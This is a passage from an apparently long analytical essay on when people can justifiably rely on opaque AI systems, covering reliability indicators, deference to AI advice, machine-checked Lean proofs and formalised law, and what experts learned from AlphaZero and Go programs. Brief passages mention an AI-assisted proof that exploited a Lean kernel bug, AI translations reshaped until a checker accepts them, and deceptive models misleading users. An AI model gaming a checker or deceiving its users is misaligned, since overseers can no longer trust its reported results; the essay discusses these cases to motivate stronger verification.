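In Goldman's original theory, it is enough that the process is reliable, and the believer does not have to show that it is. Durán and Formanek object that this cannot explain why scientists take such trouble to test their methods. They also require reasons for thinking the computation reliable, and reasons for trusting the tests that supplied those reasons. They admit that they cannot say where this chain ends, so their theory faces a regress much like the one Durán and Jongsma later raised against explanation tools.

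Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a computation is reliable, later called reliability indicators. One is verification and validation. Verification, in their sense, means checking that the software correctly carries out the calculation its designers intended, which is narrower than checking that a particular decision is right. Engineers at the hospital might give the system cases with known answers and confirm that it does not mix up two units for measuring blood sugar. Validation means comparing the results with the world, as when researchers check past recommendations against what happened to the patients.

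Robustness analysis tests whether a result depends on an accidental feature of the model. The engineers could retrain the system from a different random starting point, or change a blood pressure reading by less than the cuff's margin of error. If the recommended treatment changes, the doctor has less reason to trust the recommendation.

The hospital would want to know how similar methods had succeeded and failed elsewhere. It would also want to know whether the developers had learned from disasters such as the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses.

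Expert knowledge is the remaining source. A kidney specialist might point out that the developers counted patients who had only moved to another hospital as "recovered". Durán and Formanek consider expert opinion rather weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic. They think verification and validation are often decisive.

The list is open-ended. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Response to our reviewers*, accept a critic's suggestion to add measures of the uncertainty of each result. They also say that doctors should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. In the hospital case, "reasonable" should not mean "what the doctor would have chosen", because then the system could never correct a doctor.

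### More than a hit rate

In *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán argues that justified trust in a system requires more than a high hit rate. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos, of which some 730 showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted for them. The network learned to rank a random "criminal" photo above a random "non-criminal" one about 95% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48%, about chance, which suggested that it had not merely memorised the photos.

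Durán still rates the network unreliable, because crime is a legal and social category and neither the network nor the researchers' interpretation of its output drew on any knowledge of crime. A defender of hit rates could reply that this was simply a bad track record. Durán also wonders whether the score would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos.

The example raises a problem for the theory, because aspirin also lacked an accepted explanation for most of its history. Durán would presumably answer that a system can connect with established knowledge in two ways. Its designers can build accepted science into it, or other people can check its outputs against what is already known. Aspirin passes the second way, since doctors could tell whether the pain had gone. The hospital's system can pass the same way if trials show that its patients do better, while the face classifier fails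 both ways.

Durán sorts the indicators into three groups: technical robustness, scientific practice and the social process by which a community accepts a result. As an example of the third, he discusses baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system called BenevolentAI helped researchers identify as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely agreed that some patients should not take it, and laboratory testing continued. The hospital could likewise ask whether outside specialists have had a proper chance to challenge the system's results.

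A system that is reliable in one place may also be less reliable in another. Durán reports that when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement. These results are a reason for each hospital to run its own tests, but they are weaker evidence that Watson was wrong, because a system better than the local doctors would also disagree with them.

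Even a justified belief in an algorithm's prediction does not settle how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that reliably detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and are trying to be safe.

### Dividing the work of justification

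A doctor on a night shift cannot check all these indicators. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) make two changes to the theory and then propose dividing the work among institutions.

Some argue that reliability is a property of the person and the machine together. Suppose a robot's screen labels an object "door, 100%". A newcomer may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will look again. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process or an unreliable one, depending on who reads it. The reliability required should also rise with the stakes. A hazy memory that the bank opens on Saturdays may be good enough if being wrong means a small fine, but not if it means disaster. Likewise, a system reliable enough to schedule appointments might not be reliable enough to choose chemotherapy.

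Most users and patients cannot assess any of this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt give a central role to certifiers, institutions that test systems against recognised standards while other experts scrutinise their work. Developers would give certifiers a "construction model" listing the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Certifiers would also check the users' training. Schmidt and Blatt's example is a rescue robot that maps radiation for the police. The map shows only radiation from solid objects, so an officer who does not know this could walk into a contaminated laboratory that looks safe.

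In the hospital case, the developer would document the system, a certifier would test it in use by doctors, the hospital would monitor its own results, and the doctor would learn where not to rely on it. This resembles the version of understanding first in which specialists understand a system on everyone's behalf. Schmidt and Blatt accept that certifiers need some knowledge of the system's inner workings, and they doubt that reliability can replace explanation in every sensitive use. But their certifiers mainly need to know how the system might fail, which requires less than knowing why it made a particular recommendation.

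### Evidence for choosing between experts

To the patient, the doctor and the system are two advisers who disagree. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts, and identifies five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties, signs of bias, and track records.

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding, which AI systems lack, and that a person and an AI system can together form an expert only if the person uses the system well. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) answers a similar objection by arguing that an AI system can be a source of authority without being an expert. Goldman's five sources are useful either way, because the patient still has to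 decide whose advice to take.

Arguments are the evidence of expertise that carries over least well from people to AI systems. A novice usually cannot judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks the novice can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign of expertise, since a good debater can give them without knowing more. Many predictive models give no arguments, and language models give smooth ones on almost any subject, so fluency is an even weaker sign in a language model.

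Agreement helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. A guru's thousand followers add nothing to the guru's opinion. Goldman shows this with probabilities. When a second expert agrees with the first, the novice should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

If the second expert copies the first, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. Ten copies of one model therefore count as one adviser, and ten models trained on much the same data may count as little more. However, engineers can test how often two models make the same mistakes on cases with known answers, which is much harder with two professors.

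Third parties can certify AI systems as they certify people, but a credential isn't the same evidence of competence for a machine as for a person. A medical degree is informative partly because earlier graduates of the same training turned out to be competent. A model that passes a medical exam was trained very differently, and may fail where no graduate would.

Bias also remains a concern. An AI system has no financial interests of its own, so the bias comes mostly from the people behind it, such as a developer who wants to sell it. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A hospital should therefore ask who funded the studies behind a system's track record.

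Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, and they are most useful when the expert is a machine. People without training can't predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right. Software is easier to check this way because researchers can run it on past cases with known outcomes. Treatment choices are harder to check than eclipse predictions, so a hospital needs trials to learn which adviser does better on average.

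### Replacing one's own reasons

If the record favours the system, the doctor still has to decide what to do with the reasons for disagreeing with it. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should preempt one's own reasons, meaning that it should replace them rather than be weighed alongside them. The main argument for this draws on Joseph Raz's work on authority and rests on track records. If an authority is right more often than I am, I will be right most often by adopting its judgement every time, and mixing in my own will usually make me less accurate.

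Suppose, again with invented figures, that a patient could have either of two treatments, and each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone examines the patient. The system picks the better one 85% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 patients, they will disagree about 290. The system will be right about 170 of these and the doctor about 120. A doctor who always defers to the system will choose correctly for 850 patients, and a doctor who never defers will choose correctly for 800. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree will average 825. If the same patients tend to be hard for both, the case for deferring is stronger. For example, if both were right about 750 patients, the system would be right in two-thirds of their disagreements.

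Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system:

- Authorities can miss reasons that a less expert person has. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken theirs into account.
- People can get stuck with a bad authority that their community has taught them to trust. Human experts sometimes reveal their weakness by hesitating or contradicting themselves, but AI systems may give fewer such signs.
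- Someone who drops their own reasons should get better ones in return. A human expert can usually supply some, while an opaque system may supply only an answer.

A defender of preemption can answer the last objection by saying that getting the right treatment to the patient matters more than giving the doctor a reason for it. The other two objections are harder to dismiss because they concern errors the doctor might have caught.

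Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, in which the system's output is a weighty reason that the doctor adds to the others. In the example, weighing both judgements gives these odds in favour of the system's treatment:

(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 1.42

That is a probability of about 59%. The doctor should still follow the system, but with much less confidence than the 85% that would be justified if the doctor's own judgement were uninformative. With odds this close, a further test or a second opinion may well be worthwhile.

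The two views recommend different treatments when the doctor knows something that the system did not use. Suppose the patient stopped taking a drug last week, and this is twice as likely when the doctor's preferred treatment is the better one. The odds that the system's treatment is better fall to about 0.71, a probability of 41%, so the doctor should overrule the system. Strict preemption would have the doctor follow it anyway. Over 100 such patients, overruling the system would give about 17 more of them the better treatment. Over 100 patients for whom the new fact is irrelevant, it would give about 17 fewer the better treatment. With these figures, overruling improves treatment overall only if more than half of the exceptions doctors see are real, and the research on clinical prediction is not encouraging on that point.

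In practice, Lange's rule is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Users defer by default to a system that has earned authority. They withhold or reconsider deference if the case is outside the area where people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Lange thinks few current systems qualify for this default. The rule also keeps doctors thinking about each case, which may stop their skills from fading.

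To apply the last exception, the doctor must know what information the system received, so that she can tell whether a fact was already among its inputs. The hospital can list the inputs without anyone understanding how the system combines them. Even then, the system may have indirect information about a drug that isn't on the list, because the drug can affect the results of a blood test that is.

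## The case for checking the decision instead of the reasoning

An explanation and a track record are both indirect evidence that a decision is right, but sometimes people can check the decision itself. Then it doesn't matter whether the system is opaque, untested or even usually wrong, because they can throw the wrong answers away. When they accept an answer, they do so because it passed the check, not out of deference to the system.

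### Checking and finding

Checking a decision instead of the reasoning is useful mainly because checking an answer often takes far less ability than finding it. Suppose someone wants to write 10,403 as a product of two smaller numbers. They can divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, and they will fail 25 times before they get to 101. Someone who already has the answer, 101 × 103, can confirm it with one multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply almost instantly, but the search may take longer than anyone can wait.

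Checking saves more work for some claims than for others. A system that reports that 10,427 is prime can't offer two factors to multiply. The obvious check is to try all 26 primes up to 101, which repeats the original search. Mathematicians have found quicker ways to confirm that a large number is prime, but many claims that nothing better exists, such as "No other treatment would suit this patient better", have no such shortcut.

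### What Lean checks

In mathematics, checking can be completely mechanical. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives David Hilbert's century-old definition of a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement B is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "if A, then B". To check that B follows, a reader only has to find those two statements, which takes no insight and no idea of where the proof is going.

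Fully formal proofs have so many lines that people leave the checking to computers. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts or rejects each proof. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

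Until recently, the obstacle was writing the formal proof. Writing the one for the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines, which would take five months to read at one line a second, day and night, but nobody needs to read them to know that the theorem is proved.

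### What a person still has to read

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind, as the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains. So a person can skip the proof but has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. It is easy to write a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean may accept a proof of the wrong statement. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also warns that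 anyone can write some other statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

Fermat's theorem takes about two lines to state, but other theorems take much more reading. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43.1-million-line proof of a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to a Xena post, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions needed to understand the statement, or roughly one for every 7,700 lines of the proof. That is far less to read than the proof, but the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of those definitions. The author thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the code proves it, presumably because a garbled list would probably be false and so could not be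 proved.

### Trusting the checker

Anyone who skips the proof is relying on Lean, and Lean can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that from any positive whole number, you always reach 1 if you keep halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1. Lean accepted the disproof although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of an independently written checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the problem.

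Lean now comes with four additional checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them has a proof of its own consistency, which AI models wrote under heavy human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is still partly circular. For AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed, the Lean Language Reference recommends writing the statement in a separate trusted file, running the proof where it cannot tamper with anything, and using several checkers. The result could still be wrong if one bug affected every checker or if a person misstated the theorem.

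In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He has a point, since people who rely on Lean are trusting its record and the experts who understand it. But they only have to trust a small program that stays the same from one proof to the next, not the AI system that wrote the proof, which may be opaque and may even be trying to cheat.

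### The October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an internal model produced the results. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code, so no machine had checked them.

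By itself, this is weak evidence for machine checking. There was really only one error, and since about 55% of the manuscripts had no code, it was slightly more likely than not to be among them by chance. The way Lean works is better evidence, because it rejects any step that does not follow from the earlier lines, including one that depends on a wrong sign. Formalisation has also exposed a problem in a proof written by people. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton and colleagues found an issue in a published argument for one of the theorems involved and had to take another route.

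Manuscripts with Lean code also need some care. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and it had warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

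Even a complete Lean proof does not show that the accompanying manuscript is correct. When an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Someone who only needs the theorem can use the Lean proof, but anyone reading the manuscript to learn why the theorem is true may be learning an argument that no machine has checked.

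### Correct but not understood

Mathematicians had argued about unreadable proofs long before these AI systems existed. Under the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to work through more cases than anyone could check by hand. William Thurston argued in a 1994 essay that the controversy over their proof reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. Researchers have since formalised the proof, which removes most of the remaining doubt but doesn't help mathematicians understand why the theorem is true.

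Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes another remark of Thurston's: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Some responses to the AI proofs of 2026 go further. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be something people can share, follow and gain insight from. By that definition, they say, AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

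In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) welcomes the October results but gives a practical reason for people to understand them. Mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them to do other things, some of practical value. Aaronson adds that this reason matters less to anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas too. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

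These are good reasons to want understanding, but not reasons to doubt a checked theorem. An engineer whose design depends on the theorem needs it to be true, and it is still true even if De Toffoli and Duede would not use the word "proof". A hospital that could check its system's recommendations but never understand them would still give each patient the right treatment, even if its doctors learned little.

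### When a check becomes available

The hospital can't check its recommendations this way, and neither can most people who use AI systems. It helps to sort decisions by when a check becomes possible:

- People can check some decisions at once, such as a factorisation or a formal proof.
- They can check others only after the outcome arrives, such as a forecast that a river will flood this week.
- For the rest, there is no test that the people concerned would agree on, however long they wait.

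A forecast belongs in the middle group, but a single outcome is often weak evidence of its accuracy. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves it wrong. Over 100 such forecasts, it should rain about 70 times. Counting the rainy days tests the forecaster and builds a track record, but it does not verify any one forecast.

In the hospital case, the doctor will see whether the patient recovers, but this is only weak evidence of whether the recommended treatment was the better one, so the case only appears to belong in the middle group too. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of patients recover on the better treatment for them and 60% on the other. The doctor gives the recommended treatment, thinking it has a 50% chance of being the better one. If the patient recovers, that probability rises only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%. If the patient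 does not recover, it falls to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43%.

Parts of the recommendation are easier to check. The doctor can repeat a suspicious blood test before acting, or make sure that the patient isn't allergic to the drug. Some treatments are also reversible. The doctor can start the recommended blood pressure drug, measure its effect for a few weeks and switch if it doesn't work well enough. But if the decision is whether to operate, the outcome will be known too late to help this patient. The hospital then can't check the decision this way and has to rely on the system's track record with earlier patients.

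A long-range policy, such as a pension reform meant to bring benefits in 50 years, is even harder to check. Nobody will see how the country would have done without it, and many other things will change in the meantime. People may also disagree about whether higher pensions were worth the higher taxes, so even knowing every outcome would not settle whether the decision was right. Wentworth's worry about clients who can't tell good work from bad fully applies here. Researchers have proposed partial substitutes for a direct check, such as having AI systems debate each other.

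### Splitting a legal judgement

A legal judgement often has some parts that people can check immediately and others that no agreed test can settle. In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose treating the two kinds separately. A language model would translate statutes and precedents into a formal language based on Catala, a programming language for law. A small program independent of the model would check the result, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof. The model would write an explanation only after this check, so a mistake in the explanation could not affect the verified result.

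Deadlines are a simple example. In German law, a one-month period that starts with an event ends on the same date in the next month, or on that month's last day if the date doesn't exist. If the period ends on a Saturday, Sunday or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. If a letter arrives on 31 January 2026, the period would end on 28 February, but that is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. A lawyer can confirm this with a calendar. The software could also prove that the deadline never falls before the event.

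Other legal terms have what lawyers call open texture, which means it is sometimes unclear how they apply. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but may or may not cover toy cars. For these terms, Heydari and Leowald would have the software check only the structure of the argument and mark the points that people need to judge. American courts, for example, consider five factors when deciding whether an activity affects commerce between states enough for Congress to regulate it. The software could check that an argument covers all five in the right order, but a person would have to judge whether the activity is "economic in nature". A bad argument can pass this check, so a lawyer should not treat passing as support for the conclusion.

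The deadline calculation has the same weakness as a Lean proof. If the model's code states the wrong rule, the software will confirm a wrong answer. Heydari and Leowald propose testing translations on worked examples from legal commentaries and putting the code beside the statute so that experts can compare them. Catala has helped find a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits. In a separate study of French tax law, 88.8% of the Catala code that the language model GPT-4.1 wrote was syntactically valid, but valid code can still state the wrong rule. Heydari and Leowald have not yet compared their design with existing legal AI.

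They expect the checkable part of law to grow as courts decide more cases. If a court has banned mopeds from the park because they are fast and dangerous, a later court has to treat an equally fast and dangerous motor scooter the same way. But in one of their own examples, a formal check against an earlier ruling would have confirmed an answer that the US Supreme Court went on to reject. An appeals court had treated that ruling as settling that a dredge, a machine for digging under water, was not a vessel, and the Supreme Court held that it was.

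## Can people learn what a superior system knows?

When a hospital can't check an AI system's recommendation, its doctors could judge it better if they had learned what the system knows that they don't. The argument that people must understand a system before relying on it assumes they can learn this. The best evidence on whether people can comes from board games, where programs have outplayed every human for years and researchers can measure what people learn from them.

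### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that it still learned many human chess concepts, which researchers could read from the trained network's internal numbers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that were new to people and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

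The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge and represented it as a set of weights. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, and the two layers they searched each produce 16,384 of them. A concept's weights combine these numbers into one score, as the weights on the doctor's card combined yes/no factors.

To find the weights, the researchers used the search AlphaZero runs before it moves, which explores many continuations. They took the continuation AlphaZero preferred and several it rated worse, and computed weights that gave the preferred one a higher score at every step. Many sets of weights can do this, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. They assumed that a good plan has a reason behind it, and that the weights would pick out something the good plan had and the worse ones lacked.

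Most of the concepts this method finds are useless for teaching because they are already known or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas it had learned late in training. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to another AI, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move less than 20% of the time on positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students taught this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

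To test for novelty, the researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns consistently gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of candidates passed both filters.

The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, and no two players shared a concept. In the first phase, they tried to solve four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, but without names or explanations for the concepts. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Counting the repeats, each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles.

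In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The seemingly wasteful detour worked because the pawn's advance exposed Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

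All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16. Together, the players improved from 25% to 47%.

This is the best evidence so far that a superhuman system can teach experts something new, but it shows little about how much they can learn. The study had only four players and no control group. Working through a dozen strange puzzles might teach anyone to look harder for counterintuitive moves, even if they learned none of the concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it is less likely with top players because they already search for such moves. A comparison group that studied ordinary computer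 puzzles would have helped to settle this. It would also have shown whether looking inside AlphaZero produced better lessons for people, as it did for the AI students.

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If nobody had learned anything and the puzzles were equally hard, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would still have risen about 5% of the time. A puzzle counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good sign, but an equally good alternative would have counted as a mistake. The study did not test whether the players did better in real games.

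The grandmasters also learned something different from what many people have in mind when they say understanding should come before reliance. They learned from examples, and the researchers admitted that it was not immediately clear what the puzzles for a concept had in common. A doctor taught this way might learn to recognise patients who do better on an unexpected drug but be unable to say why. The doctor could use this knowledge when the system was down, but it would not help much with finding the flaw in a particular recommendation. The learning was also limited, as the grandmasters still missed more than half of the puzzles after their lesson.

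### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from a superior system. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, and players soon had free programs that were also superhuman. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had the superhuman program KataGo choose a move, then compared the chances of winning after its move and after the player's. If KataGo's move gave a 60% chance and the player's gave 57%, the player's decision scored 97 out of 100. Scores changed little for the first 66 years and then rose sharply.

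Several results suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained. Players got better at replying when an opponent departed from the program's preferred line. Moves that broke with all previous games improved relative to other moves. Before these programs, they were on average 0.61 points worse, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, they were only 0.09 points worse.

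The timing alone doesn't show that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The review also cites a study in which the quality of moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

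Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, studied a change in playing style that bears on how many interacting variables people can process. They measured tension, which is how strongly the fates of different groups of stones and contested areas depend on each other, so that a single move can affect several at once. In professional games, tension began to rise around 2008, when earlier, weaker programs were appearing, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed above its old level. General improvement probably doesn't explain this, because among amateurs, stronger players have less tension in their games. So professionals seem to have learned from the programs to leave more of the board unsettled. But they haven't learned to handle these positions as well as the programs do. Their error rates climb as the fights accumulate, while the programs'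 errors seem to stay low.

Human players remain far behind the best Go programs. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded a rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. If the two ratings are on the same scale, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. A decade of study has made highly motivated experts better at Go, but they are still nowhere near able to vet a program's moves by their own judgement.

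Go players also accepted the program's estimate of who was winning before they understood it, and then tried to work out the reasons. As far as Daniel Filan knew around 2020, they didn't learn by looking inside the programs. In a comment under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Filan adds that nobody seemed to know even whether the programs had learned the mathematics of the late endgame, the only part of Go for which people have a satisfactory theory.

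Doctors could not easily learn this way. A Go player can enter thousands of positions into a program in a month, try an alternative move and see at once how the program's estimate changes. A doctor could also ask the hospital's system what it would recommend if the patient's sodium were normal. But Go players know from game results that the program is right far more often than they are, and they risk only losing a game while they learn.

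### Models that teach

Neither AlphaZero nor the Go programs adapted their lessons to the student. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that language models should. In agentic interpretability, a model infers what the user knows and misunderstands over a long conversation, and uses this to choose what to explain next. It offers explanations without being asked, because a user who lacks a concept may not know what to ask. The user also forms a picture of how the model thinks.

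Kim and colleagues base this on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. They imagine a conversational version of AlphaZero that detects when a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It would then set puzzles at that level and introduce a new superhuman concept in small steps, answering questions along the way. The concept might need its own name so that the student and the model can discuss it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people and machines categorize the world differently, so people need new words for machines' concepts.

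Kim and colleagues do not make understanding a condition of using a model. They value it for its own sake and want it to keep people from falling further behind as models improve. They consider their approach less suitable for high-stakes situations where a model might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour and a deceptive model could mislead the student. They think directly inspecting the model's internals may be better in those cases. They also suggest combining the two methods, with researchers questioning a model while altering its internals to compare its account with what they observe.

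So the proposal is of limited use if doctors' understanding of a system is meant to be a safeguard, because it works best when the model is cooperative, and doctors would need some other way to know that it was.

Whether a model can teach is at least easy to test in principle. In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie called a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could pass on what it had learned to people in a form they could use. Researchers now measure this as a difference between two groups:

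effect of teaching = average score after the machine's explanation − average score after studying examples alone

Both groups are tested on new problems. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a demanding version of this test, in which scientists taught by an AI must solve problems, make predictions or design experiments that they couldn't before.

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, ran an experiment of this kind with 144 people recruited online. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit in as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose a test that splits the suspected parts in half. With eight suspects, an even split leaves four whatever the result, while testing one against the other seven will usually leave seven. A program learned this strategy, and language models turned it into explanations. One group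 practised without an explanation, another read the language models' explanations, and a third read short ones written by experts. Everyone then tried new circuits and two related kinds of problem, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three. When the researchers looked only at people who had done well on their first problem, the experts' short explanations helped with circuits, but the language models' longer ones did not. Yet language models acting as judges had rated explanations like these longer ones above the hand-written ones that worked in earlier experiments. A developer who relied on such ratings would have thought the teaching had succeeded.

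The models in this experiment date from early 2025 and are much weaker than today's, so newer ones might do better. Language models can already help to teach established material. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British classrooms in which some pupils had help from a human tutor and others from an AI model supervised by a human tutor. Pupils helped by the supervised AI answered the first question of the next unit correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a tutor alone. The margins of error overlap, so the AI may have added little. The tutors also knew the material already and could override the AI, which nobody could do as reliably if the AI were teaching something no human knew.

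*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) had language models study how experts behaved and write down the know-how behind it. These accounts improved decisions and narrowed the score gap between experts and novices by more than the experts' own accounts did. A language model might similarly be able to write a useful lesson by studying the recommendations of a system that decides well but can't explain itself. But the know-how in the study came from people, and an account of a superhuman system would be harder to check.

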